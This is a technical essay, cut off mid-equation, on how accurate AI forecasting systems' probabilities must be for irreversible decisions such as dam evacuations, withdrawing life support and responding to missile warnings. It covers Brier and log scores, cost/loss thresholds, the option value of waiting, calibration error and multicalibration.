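# Calibration requirements for AI forecasts used in irreversible high-stakes decisions

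## Forecasts from AI models and the decisions they feed

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the likelihood of a defined event within a defined time. Weather services issue them daily, and insurers, bookmakers and intelligence analysts use similar estimates. The newest source is AI forecasters, which are language models, usually with search tools and several runs combined, that output probability forecasts on almost any question a user enters. The best of these systems now forecast about as well as the best people. The latest comparison, in Wilson's (2026) *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, ended in a statistical tie.

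AI forecasts are cheap, so people want to use them for more than tournaments. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that a team of expert human forecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, and discusses asking AI forecasters policy questions instead, such as how a vaccine mandate would change the number of deaths. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, the technical report on a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater, mention military threat assessment among the uses of forecasting. They also caution that their work does not remove the need for human oversight in high-stakes decisions. Some of those decisions are irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo their main effects without unacceptable expense or harm.

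### What a forecast has to specify

*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, July 2026) describes a trial of an AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch. Some philanthropists had just started a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, and Alexander asked how likely the US rate of colds was to halve by 2040. The system estimated 7%, using 212 sources. The forecast took five minutes and cost $8. A rival system estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster (someone with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) estimated 5–10%, depending on how one interpreted the question's ambiguous wording.

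A probability is meaningless unless readers know what event it refers to. The event needs a description precise enough that two honest people would agree on whether it had happened, a closing date, and a resolution rule that names the test or data source that will settle the matter. The forecasting site Metaculus calls these criteria the backbone of a question in its *Question writing and submission guidelines*. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* illustrates what happens without them with the question "Will Waymo expand to London?", which could be settled by a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, and those may come months apart.

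Even careful people write forecasting questions that are hard to resolve. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* recounts a 2016 bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat for under $100. As the deadline approached, it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant, and the two bettors needed an arbiter. The forecast about colds has a similar weakness. The United States does not routinely count colds across the whole population, so the rate could halve without anyone being able to show it. FutureSearch's system included this caveat in its own answer.

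Suppose a forecaster gives a 7% chance that colds will halve by 2040, and a count later shows that they did. The forecast was not necessarily wrong, because events with a true probability of 7% happen about one time in fourteen. A single outcome can refute a forecast outright only if the forecast was exactly 0 or exactly 1. The outcome is still some evidence, and it favors a rival who said 70% by a factor of ten. If colds do not halve, the outcome separates low forecasts much less well. Someone who said 0.7% gave that result a probability of 99.3%, against 93% for the forecaster who said 7%, and that difference is too small to show which forecast was better.

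Alexander reports in the November essay that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem (a famous mathematical problem with a million-dollar prize) that year. AI did solve one. Alexander counts the forecast as a failure because it belongs to a long run of forecasts that all underestimated AI progress. That run is much stronger evidence than any single miss, since an event given a 5% chance should still happen about one time in twenty.

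### Calibration, discrimination and scores

So we judge a forecaster on many forecasts, and we assess calibration and discrimination separately. Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so events given a 10% probability happen 10% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. The table shows three invented forecasters, each forecasting the same 20 events, of which 8 happened.

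| Forecaster | Stated probability | Events | Happened | Observed frequency | Brier score over all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 0.24 |
| B | 10% | 10 | 1 | 10% | 0.15 |
| B | 70% | 10 | 7 | 70% | |
| C | 40% | 10 | 1 | 10% | 0.20 |
| C | 60% | 10 | 7 | 70% | |

A stated the overall frequency 20 times, so A has perfect calibration but no discrimination. B has both. C sorted the events exactly as B did and so discriminates just as well, but C's forecasts are too close to 50% to match the frequencies. C's fault is much easier to correct than A's. Anyone with C's record can read "40%" as 10% and "60%" as 70%, but no formula can work out from A's forecasts which events were likely.

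The last column holds the most common measure of accuracy. It comes from a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. In the form now usual for yes/no events, with $p_i$ the forecast and $o_i$ equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, the Brier score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-o_i)^2 .$$

Lower is better, 0 is perfect, and always saying 50% earns 0.25. The forecast of 7% for colds will score $0.07^2 = 0.0049$ if colds do not halve and $0.93^2 = 0.8649$ if they do. (Brier's original formula adds up the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain" separately, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives numbers twice as large. It is worth checking which version a publication uses.)

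The logarithmic score, which Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace back to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952, depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually occurred. As a penalty it is

$$-\bigl[\,o\ln p+(1-o)\ln(1-p)\,\bigr].$$

The logarithmic penalty for the same 7% forecast is $-\ln 0.93 \approx 0.073$ if colds do not halve and $-\ln 0.07 \approx 2.66$ if they do. This penalty has no upper limit, whereas the Brier penalty on a single forecast is at most 1. A forecaster who gives a 0% chance to something that then happens receives an infinite logarithmic penalty, which later forecasts cannot offset.

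Both are proper scoring rules: their expected value is best when forecasters report their true belief. For the Brier score this takes one line. If someone believes $p$ and states $q$, the score they expect is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2 = p(1-p)+(q-p)^2,$$

which is smallest at $q=p$. Not every sensible-looking score has this property. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, gives the plain distance $|p-o|$ as a counterexample. Under that rule anyone whose belief is below one half does best to state 0, so an engineer who thought a dam had a 7% chance of failing would get the best expected score by reporting no chance at all.

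Forecaster C is badly calibrated but gets a better Brier score than A, who is perfectly calibrated, because the score combines calibration with discrimination. A good score therefore does not establish that events a forecaster gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. As Brier recognized, perfect calibration does not make forecasts useful either. The most useful forecasts are generally those near 0 or 1, but a forecaster must be able to justify them.

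Scores also depend on how hard the questions are, which is why Alexander dismisses claims of the form "it gets 85% of questions right". ForecastBench, a running test of AI forecasters, adjusts for difficulty and now reports a Brier Index, which Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* describes as the Brier score converted to a scale from 0 to 100%. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, explains that a perfect forecaster gets 100 and someone who gives every event a 50% chance gets 50. The typical superforecaster gets 68.9, the same as someone who gave a 68.9% chance to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that didn't. This corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097. Matching the best human forecasters is therefore a real achievement, but it still leaves an AI far from certainty.

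### How an AI forecaster arrives at a number

Most AI forecasters follow one recipe, which *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) describes as an off-the-shelf language model with retrieval of documents and several samples combined. A good specimen is the system of the company Cassi, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, described it in January 2026:

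1. The system splits the question into sub-questions and writes search queries. (For the colds, a sub-question might be how far infections fell during the pandemic lockdowns.)
2. It searches the web and keeps only the results that are relevant and recent.
3. More than one model then forecasts from this material. In the run described, the models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.
4. Another language model analyses their reasoning and produces a final forecast.
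5. If the question comes from a prediction platform, the system compares its forecast with the market price. Where the two differ a lot, a language model may review the forecast and change it.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the architecture was much the same in July 2026, when Cassi's system led the ranking.

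Each step affects the forecast. Searching makes it depend on what the search returns, and *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026), which tested eight such systems, found that a single fake news article changes their forecasts. Several runs are necessary because any one run may miss a key fact, use the wrong base rate (how often events of that sort happen in general) or give an odd result by chance. On 498 ForecastBench questions, Alur and colleagues measured a Brier score of 0.1182 for a single run of their system and 0.1140 for the plain average of ten.

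When Alur and colleagues had a language model read the forecasts from all ten runs and settle on a number, it did worse than the average because it gave too much weight to outliers. A supervisor model improved on the average by looking for points on which the runs disagreed, searching for facts that would resolve them, and overriding the average only when it was highly confident. This brought the score to 0.1125.

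The market check improved Cassi's score by nearly 0.01, a large gain by the standards of these comparisons. But the check requires a prediction market, and there is none for whether a particular patient will wake up. Alur and colleagues warn against applying scores that depend on market prices to fields without such prices.

Some systems add a last step, recalibration, which means adjusting a forecaster's probabilities with a formula fitted to its past errors. Alur and colleagues had noticed that language models hedge, saying perhaps 60% where 85% would be right. Their remedy borrows a fixed constant from earlier research and multiplies the log-odds of the forecast by it:

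$$\ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}=\sqrt{3}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

This formula pushes every forecast away from 50%, so 30% becomes 19%. It lowered the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, with the biggest gains on forecasts that started between 20% and 40% or between 60% and 80%. Its effect is much more drastic near zero, where 7% becomes 1.1% and 1% becomes 0.035%, or roughly one chance in 2,900. That last change barely affects the Brier score (the gain is 0.0001 if the event does not happen), so a better average is very little evidence that the small probabilities improved. When a decision depends on a small probability, this adjustment is the first part of the pipeline to ask about.

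Practice also differs most on this correction. Cassi does not apply one because it found current models broadly well calibrated without it. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of recent analyses, reports that a correction of the same family, fitted to earlier forecasts, improved the Brier scores of competing bots by 0.016 on yes/no questions. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied the $\sqrt{3}$ version to its own averaged forecasts and made them slightly worse, 0.154 against 0.152. Presumably the correction helps forecasters that hedge and harms those that do not. Because practice differs, two systems can both report "1%" when one's forecast was 1% before the final step and the other's was 7%.

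### Three decisions

Three examples will recur, because in each of them someone might plausibly consult a model and nobody gets to try again.

The first decision is whether to take protective action against a disaster, such as evacuating a town below a weakening dam or deliberately flooding a valley to spare a city downstream. Officials want to know the probability that the dam will fail, or the river will top its banks, within the next day or two. Most evacuees can go home afterward, but moving frail people out of hospitals and nursing homes kills some of them, and a flooded valley does not return to its former state. Waiting may be just as irreversible, because the roads out can flood before the dam fails.

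The second decision is whether to end life support. A doctor and a family ask how likely a patient with a severe brain injury is to regain consciousness within, say, six months, and here too someone has to define "regain consciousness". If they withdraw treatment, the patient dies. Continuing treatment keeps the choice open for a while, but months of treatment that the patient would have refused can't be undone. Some patients also recover just enough to breathe unaided, and may then live for years in a condition they had said they never wanted.

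In the third case, a government receives a warning that an attack is under way and has minutes to respond. It needs to know the probability that missiles are in the air now. It cannot call back a missile launched in reply, and if the warning was false, the reply starts a war. If the warning was true and the government waits, it may lose people it could have sheltered and its means to respond.

Doing nothing is not a safe default in any of these cases, so a decision-maker cannot simply refuse to act without near-certainty. An average over 498 questions also offers little reassurance. Someone who bets on hundreds of forecasts can absorb the bad ones and benefit from a small edge overall, but the official, the family and the government each act on one probability for one event. That probability may be a small one that a formula has made much smaller. When is a model's probability good enough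 to act on if there is no second try?

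## What irreversibility demands of a probability

How accurate a probability needs to be depends on the decision threshold, the probability above which acting is better than not acting. The threshold follows from how bad each possible mistake would be, so a decision-maker can work it out before anyone makes a forecast.

### Deriving the threshold

Meteorologists use a simple model. A protective action costs $C$ whether or not the bad event happens, and averts a loss $L$ if it does. Someone who acts pays $C$ for certain. Someone who does nothing loses $L$ with probability $p$, or $pL$ on average. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when

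$$p>\frac{C}{L}.$$

In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson give the example of a user whose precautions cost a tenth of the potential loss. That user should take them whenever the forecast probability of the loss exceeds 10%.

Roulston and Smith's *The boy who cried wolf* applies the same model to the fable. $C$ is the work the villagers leave undone when they run up the hill, and $L$ is the flock. If the flock is worth 20 lost mornings, they should run whenever the chance of a wolf exceeds 5%, even though almost 19 cries in 20 might then be false. When $L$ is much larger than $C$, most justified warnings will be false alarms. Roulston and Smith suggest that the boy's mistake may have been to overestimate how rational the villagers were.

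Sometimes it is easier to put a price on each of the two mistakes. If acting needlessly costs $c_{FP}$ and failing to act when needed costs $c_{FN}$, the threshold is

$$p^*=\frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}},$$

as Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, set it out. In one of their examples, unnecessary support for a student costs 100 and failing to help a student who then drops out costs 1,000, so the threshold is 9.1%. (This is the same rule as before. The needless action costs $C$, and the missed one costs $L-C$, because whoever did nothing at least saved $C$.) Thresholds can also be very high. A government that considered a missile launch on a false warning 99 times as bad as failing to answer a real attack should launch only above 99%.

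Now take a case where protection is very cheap compared with the loss, $C=1$ and $L=500$. The threshold is 0.2%. Suppose two forecasters are each wrong by a factor of ten:

- The first says 1% when the truth is 0.1%. The user acts and pays 1, when doing nothing would have cost 0.5 on average. The error wastes 0.5.
- The second says 0.1% when the truth is 1%. The user does nothing and loses 5 on average, when acting would have cost 1. The error costs 4.

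The second error is eight times as expensive, but the Brier score penalizes the two equally, by 0.000081 in expectation. The logarithmic score penalizes the second about twice as heavily. (Some measures of calibration are built on decisions to close this gap.)

Errors that leave the forecast on the correct side of the threshold don't change the decision. A forecast of 5% when the true probability is 30% would be a bad miss in a tournament, but here the user buys protection either way. Accuracy matters near the threshold of 0.2%. The $\sqrt3$ correction that some AI forecasters apply moves every forecast below about 2.7% to below 0.2%. A user with this threshold would therefore go unprotected against a risk that the same system initially estimated at 2.5%.

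### What waiting is worth

So far, the decision-maker has had to act now or never. Often, they can also wait until they know more. The gain from keeping the choice open is the option value of waiting.

Consider a commitment that pays 10 if it is safe and loses 60 if it is not. Let $r$ be the risk that it is unsafe. Committing now is worth

$$10(1-r)-60r=10-70r,$$

which is positive when $r$ is below one seventh, or 14.3%. If there is no chance to wait, that is the threshold. Now suppose that waiting costs 2 and reveals for certain whether the commitment is safe. Someone who waits pays the 2 and then commits only if it is safe, which is worth

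$$10(1-r)-2=8-10r.$$

Committing at once beats waiting only when $10-70r>8-10r$, which means $r<2/60$, or 3.3%.

| Risk that it is unsafe | Commit now | Wait, then choose | Never commit | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.3 | 7.9 | 0 | Commit now |
| 5% | 6.5 | 7.5 | 0 | Wait |
| 10% | 3.0 | 7.0 | 0 | Wait |
| 20% | −4.0 | 6.0 | 0 | Wait |
| 85% | −49.5 | −0.5 | 0 | Never commit |

Waiting is now the best choice when the probability is between two thresholds, 3.3% and 80%. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two similar thresholds for medicine. A doctor should neither test nor treat when the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing when it is above the higher one.

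The idea that irreversible choices deserve extra caution, even from people who do not mind risk, comes from two papers. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can justify restricting an activity. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Planners commonly replaced each uncertain quantity with its average and compared the totals. Henry proved that this method leads to irreversible choices too often because it ignores what planners could learn before choosing.

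Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, turned the idea into a rule that committing is justified only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that later news will reveal a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake. In the example above, the condition is $2>60r$. Only the possibility of bad news is a reason to wait, since someone who has already committed still benefits from good news. Bernanke also pointed out that a project's expected gain is a poor guide to timing, because a project with a small expected gain may be worth starting today while one with an enormous expected gain is worth postponing.

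The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularized this way of thinking in a 1994 book that treats an investment opportunity like a financial option. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives a simple example. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 now, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal chances. At a 10% interest rate, building now is worth $300, but waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386. If the firm had to decide now or never, it should build as long as the chance of a price fall is no more than 80%. If it can wait, it should build now only when that chance is below about 12%.

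Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that the environmental economists' "quasi-option value" differs from Dixit and Pindyck's option value, although Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, had argued that the two were formally equivalent. Quasi-option value is the value of what one learns, given that one waits, while Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the net advantage of being able to wait. At a risk of 5% in the example, learning is worth 3, because it avoids a 5% chance of losing 60, but being able to wait is worth only 1, because waiting reduces the payoff by 2. Confusing the two values can lead to the wrong decision. Someone who subtracted the quasi-option value of 3 from the expected gain of 6.5 would get 3.5 and commit because the result is positive, even though waiting is worth 7.5.

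Waiting helps only if one learns something. Bernanke notes that uncertainty which is unlikely to shrink soon should not affect the decision at all. Suppose that in the example waiting reveals only half of the dangerous cases, and the rest still look safe. The threshold for committing now rises from 3.3% to 6.7%. If waiting reveals fewer than 23% of them, it is never the best choice, and the threshold returns to 14.3%. Running an AI forecaster again tomorrow costs a few dollars, but if no new evidence has arrived in the meantime, the second run adds little. (How much new evidence would move the estimate also depends on how firm it is.)

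Postponing a decision does not always preserve a real option. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models companies deciding whether to deploy AI, try it out or wait, cites earlier work on what an option requires: a credible right to choose later, a limited loss in the meantime and a meaningful later choice. Continued life support can fail the first requirement. A family may agree to three more months of treatment believing it can stop then, but if the patient has begun to breathe unaided, withdrawing the ventilator would no longer result in death.

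### Do irreversible choices need stricter forecasts?

Many people feel that a probability good enough for a bet is not good enough for an evacuation or a missile launch. One can set out the argument behind that feeling as follows:

1. Nobody can correct a mistake in an irreversible decision.
2. Mistakes do not average out, because the decision-maker faces the choice only once.
3. The mistakes are lopsided, with one kind costing far more than the other.
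4. So a probability used in an irreversible decision must meet a stricter standard than one used in an ordinary decision.

The first premise is true by definition, and the example can be used to calculate its effect. If the commitment were reversible, so that someone who found it unsafe could back out after losing 5 instead of 60, the threshold for committing now would be 66.7% without a chance to wait and 40% with one. Irreversibility lowers these thresholds to 14.3% and 3.3%, and forecasts near the tail of the scale are harder to check than forecasts near the middle. If events that a forecaster gives a 3% chance actually happen 6% of the time, about one in seven sets of a hundred such forecasts will still include three events or fewer, no more than the forecaster predicted.

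This supports a claim about where on the probability scale a forecast must be accurate, but it does not show that every irreversible decision requires a very precise number. In the example, nobody should commit now whether the risk is 40% or 60%, so a forecast of 50% is accurate enough for that decision.

Premise 2 is weaker than it looks. A family decides about life support once, but a hospital faces that kind of choice repeatedly, and a civil defence agency repeatedly decides how to respond to flood warnings. Across a whole country, some mistakes average out. The case for maximizing expected value also does not rest entirely on repetition, since most decision theorists think a sensible person should weigh outcomes by their probability even when choosing only once.

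People who appeal to premise 2 often have ruin in mind. The University of Utah's *Meteorology 5540*, a set of course notes, warns that a catastrophe whose small probability falls below the cost/loss ratio may still bankrupt the user if it occurs. This is a good reason to measure losses by how bad they are for the person who suffers them rather than in money. Losing one's last $500,000 is usually far worse than losing $1,000 five hundred times over a lifetime. Measuring a ruinous loss this way makes $L$ larger and the threshold lower, but it doesn't change the rule.

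Doctors at a hundred hospitals who each make their own estimates will make partly different mistakes. If they all consult the same model, and it underestimates recovery after one type of injury, every hospital will receive the same underestimate, and the errors will accumulate however many decisions are made. An error in a widely used AI forecaster therefore matters more than an error of the same size by one doctor, even when the decisions are reversible.

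On premise 3, lopsided costs, such as the 0.5 and 4 in the earlier example, can make a rough forecast sufficient. Suppose anyone can tell only that the probability is either 0.1% or 1%, with each equally likely. The average is 0.55%, well above the threshold of 0.2%, so the user should buy protection. Learning which probability is correct would save the user 0.5 if it is 0.1% and nothing if it is 1%, so it is worth at most 0.25, a quarter of the price of protection. Waiting to act until someone has narrowed the range would be a mistake unless that could happen quickly and cheaply.

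The premises therefore support a narrower claim than step 4. The threshold for an irreversible decision is often in the tail. A forecast used in that decision must be accurate enough near the threshold to put the decision-maker on the correct side of it, but can be crude far from it.

### Three objections

Someone who accepts expected-utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, can object that irreversibility needs no special treatment, because one can list the options, including waiting, and pick the one with the best expected result. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, says that its decision rule still uses expected values. The results of Henry and Bernanke hold for people with no aversion to risk. The irreversibility effect is clearest for all-or-nothing choices, such as launching a missile. For choices about how much to commit,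 such as a partial evacuation, economists have found cases where the prospect of learning favors committing more. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the genuine exceptions are rather special and probably unimportant in practice.

This objection is right about the rule. The extra caution in the example comes entirely from arithmetic, and anyone who includes the value of waiting and then adds a safety margin counts the same consideration twice. That value may also be small. The OECD chapter cites a study of forests in Costa Rica in which quasi-option value mattered much less than getting the ordinary costs and benefits right. But the probabilities are inputs to the arithmetic, and valuing the option to wait requires an additional one, the probability that waiting will reveal the danger in time. A forecaster's good record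 on dam failures does not show that they can predict how much tomorrow's inspection will reveal.

A second objection is that delay can also be irreversible. In the OECD chapter's climate change example, money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered, but neither can the climate that existed before the warming. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, finds a similar problem in a model of slowing AI development. Pausing work on stronger models removes the danger of each new step, but the models already in use remain dangerous during the pause. The extra time helps only to the extent that safety research produces better protection, and nobody has measured how fast it does so.

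This is a serious objection to any general advice to wait, but the option calculation can accommodate it by counting the damage as part of the loss from waiting. In the example, that loss was 2. If it exceeds about 8.6, waiting is never the best choice, and the 14.3% threshold applies again. Below a weakening dam, the loss from waiting another hour includes the chance that the roads out will flood. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* makes the related point that reversibility comes in degrees and that delay can mean missing a key window. Most evacuees can return, so an order to leave is much more reversible than a decision to stay until it is too late, and preserving the ability to change course favors acting early in this case.

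The third objection is that officials who ignore a forecast because it fails the standard, and carry on as before, are treating the probability as zero. With $C=1$ and $L=500$, that adds 4 to the average loss whenever the truth is 1%, exactly as much as believing the forecaster who said 0.1%. Governments addressed this problem in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a statement of environmental principles quoted by Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000). It holds that where there are threats of "serious and irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against them. Because decision-makers act on some probability in any case, a strict standard of evidence is safe only if it specifies what to use instead of a rejected forecast, such as a base rate, a human estimate or a wide range.

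### The requirement

A decision-maker facing an irreversible decision should state the probability threshold for acting before seeing the forecast, and require the forecast to be accurate near that threshold. Stating the threshold includes writing down what they would lose from each possible mistake, what they would lose by waiting, and what they could learn by waiting. Without these, nobody can say which action a probability of 1% supports.

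The order matters because people who already know the forecast can adjust the costs until they get the answer they wanted. AI models can do the reverse and change the forecast when they learn the costs. Yamin and colleagues asked six small language models for the probability of an event, then gave them the same evidence again along with the costs of each mistake. The models changed their probabilities, and they often chose actions that contradicted the probabilities they had just stated. Training reduced both faults, and Yamin and colleagues note that the largest models are already fairly coherent. Still, a simple precaution is to ask an AI forecaster how likely the dam is to fail without mentioning how many people live below it, unless that number affects the probability.

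To judge whether a forecaster is accurate near a threshold of 3.3%, a user needs to know how often events happened when the forecaster said 1%, 3% or 6%. In weather forecasting, *Decision-Making from Probability Forecasts using Calculations of Forecast Value* offers a way to work around poor calibration. It leaves the probabilities unchanged and uses past performance to find the stated probability at which a given user should start to act. If events given a 1% chance have happened about 5% of the time, a user with a 3.3% threshold should act on a forecast of 1%. But this method needs a record with enough events in it, which a forecaster of dam failures or missile attacks will not have.

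The best objection to the requirement is that the costs may be as uncertain as the probability. Officials can't say exactly how many deaths in a hurried hospital evacuation are equivalent to one family's home, and an invented figure would make the threshold look more precise than it is. But they can state a range. If $C$ is 1 and $L$ is between 100 and 1,000, the threshold lies between 0.1% and 1%. A forecast of 5% is then a reason to act, provided it is unlikely to be too high by more than a factor of five. A forecast of 0.01% is a reason not to act, provided it is unlikely to be too low by more than a factor of ten. If the forecast falls inside the range, even a perfect probability would not settle the decision until the officials agreed on what the losses were worth.

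## What calibration means and which kind a decision needs

A decision-maker who has set a threshold needs evidence that a forecaster's probabilities are accurate near it. Often the only evidence available is a calibration score averaged over every forecast in a test. That score can be almost perfect even if the probabilities near the threshold are wrong by a factor of ten.

### The definition and the usual score

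For perfect calibration, stated probabilities must match observed frequencies at every probability $v$ that the forecaster ever uses. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a survey of the field, write the condition as

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid p=v\,]=v,$$

where $p$ is the forecast and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

Someone who always states the base rate, like forecaster A in the first section, meets this condition without being able to tell one case from another.

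Real forecasters miss the ideal by some amount, and the most common measure of the miss is the expected calibration error:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\,y\mid p\,]-p\,\bigr|.$$

Calibration error is the average absolute gap between each stated probability and the observed frequency, weighted by how often the forecaster stated that probability. Forecaster C in the first section gave 40% to events that happened 10% of the time and 60% to events that happened 70% of the time. Half the forecasts were off by 30 points and half by 10, so the error is 0.20.

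C used only two numbers, but a forecaster who says 3.1% one day and 3.27% the next may never repeat one, and the frequency for a single event can only be 0 or 1. Evaluators therefore sort the forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compare the average forecast in each bin with the frequency there.

The measured calibration error then depends on the bins. Suppose a forecaster says 49% for events that never happen and 51% for an equal number that always do. Ten equal bins have a boundary at 50%, which separates the two groups, so the error is 0.49. With five equal bins, both groups fall in the bin from 40% to 60%, where the average forecast and the observed frequency are both 50%, so the error is zero. Gopalan and Hu note that for a forecaster like this, the error is nearly one half when the number of bins is even and zero when it is odd.

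Rare events cause a worse problem. Take 10,000 daily forecasts that a river will flood. On 9,900 days the forecast is 0.1%, which is correct. On the other 100 days it is 1%, but floods actually happen on 10% of those days. The expected calibration error is

$$0.99\times 0+0.01\times 0.09=0.0009.$$

For a user whose protection costs 1 and averts a loss of 20, the threshold is 5%. No forecast reaches 5%, so this user never acts, and the floods, 19.9 on average, cost them 398. They would have lost the same amount with no forecasts, since the base rate is far below 5%. If they had known that "1%" meant 10%, they would have bought protection on those 100 days for 100 and lost 198 on the rest, for a total of 298, which is 100 less.

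An error of 0.0009 sounds excellent only because every number involved is small. Someone who said 0% every day would score 0.002.

Binning also makes this worse. With ten equal-width bins, all 10,000 forecasts fall in the first one. The error is still 0.0009, but the binned result doesn't show that it comes entirely from 100 days. Suppose the forecaster also overstated the risk on the other 9,900 days, forecasting 0.2% instead of 0.1%. The exact error would roughly double, to 0.0019, but the binned error would fall to 0.00009 because the two mistakes almost cancel.

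Statisticians have worked on estimating the score better. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, restate an earlier result that no method can estimate its squared version accurately for every possible forecaster, however many forecasts one collects. Their alternative needs no bins. It puts the forecasts in order of size and multiplies each forecast's error by its neighbor's:

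$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(y_i-p_i)(y_{i+1}-p_{i+1}).$$

Neighbors have almost the same forecast. If that forecast is right, their errors are unrelated and the products of those errors average out to zero. If it is too low, both errors tend to be positive, and so do the products. This solves the estimation problem neatly, but the squared error of the flood forecasts is only $0.01\times0.09^2=0.000081$, so the user would see no cause for alarm even in a perfect estimate of it.

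### What a miscalibrated forecast costs

Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, derived the cost of miscalibration for a user with a given threshold. Write $t$ for the threshold and $c(p)$ for the true frequency when the forecast is $p$. In the cost/loss terms of the last section, the avoidable loss per case is

$$L\,\lvert c(p)-t\rvert$$

if $p$ and $c(p)$ are on opposite sides of $t$, and zero otherwise. On each of the 100 bad days this is $20\times0.05=1$, which gives the missing 100.

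Perfect calibration doesn't remove every avoidable loss. In an invented example, a model gives every patient with a severe brain injury a 20% chance of regaining consciousness, and 20% do, so the forecast is perfectly calibrated. But half the patients were injured in accidents and recover 35% of the time, while the other half had brains that went without oxygen and recover 5% of the time. Families who would continue treatment only if the chance was above 10% would rely on the 20% and continue in every case, which would be a mistake for the half of patients whose chance is 5%. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the spread of true probabilities behind one stated number the grouping loss. No formula that takes only the forecast as its input can reduce it, because the forecast is 20% for both kinds of patient.

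### Calibration within kinds of case

The natural response is to require calibration for each kind of patient separately. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, who were worried about discrimination, named this requirement multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). For example, a bank could give everyone in a poor community that community's average chance of repaying a loan. Its forecasts would be calibrated for the community, but the bank would refuse members who were well able to repay.

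Multicalibration starts from a collection $\mathcal{C}$ of subgroups, which may overlap. Apart from a small allowance for exceptions, it requires that for every subgroup $S$ in the collection and every stated probability $v$,

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\,y\mid p=v,\ \text{case in }S\,]-v\,\bigr|\le\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the error one is willing to tolerate. The model that says 20% for everyone fails if $\mathcal{C}$ includes patients whose brains went without oxygen.

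The collection $\mathcal{C}$ can't include every subgroup, because the days on which the river flooded are a subgroup, and any forecast below 100% was too low for those days. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues include only subgroups that someone could have picked out from the data available when the forecast was made, for example by combining four recorded attributes. They also require each subgroup to make up at least a set share of the cases, since otherwise there is too little data to learn from.

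Small subgroups also need special care in scoring because, as *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) points out, they add little to an overall error even if their forecasts are very bad. The paper's remedy is to divide each subgroup's error by its share of the cases and report the worst result. If the 100 bad days in the flood example were all days of rapid snowmelt, dividing 0.0009 by their 1% share would give 0.09, the true size of the mistake.

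This problem appears in real data. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) compared several prediction models on two standard datasets, one of them from the US Census Bureau, and in most cases the error across subgroups was significantly larger than the error for the population as a whole. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), mostly researchers at Meta, argue in *MCGrad* that companies have made little use of multicalibration partly because earlier methods required someone to list the subgroups by hand. Their method does not. For an irreversible decision, listing subgroups is less of a burden because the user already knows that cases like the one being decided are a subgroup that matters.

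### Calibration for particular decisions

One can also define calibration by what happens to people who act on the forecasts. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, were interested in forecasts with many possible outcomes, such as the different diagnoses for a skin lesion. Full calibration would mean checking every combination of probabilities the model might state, and the data needed grows exponentially with the number of diagnoses. But a doctor chooses among only a few treatments, so Zhao and colleagues asked for less. Forecasts are decision calibrated for a set of users if

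$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(\hat y,\delta(p))\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(y,\delta(p))\bigr]$$

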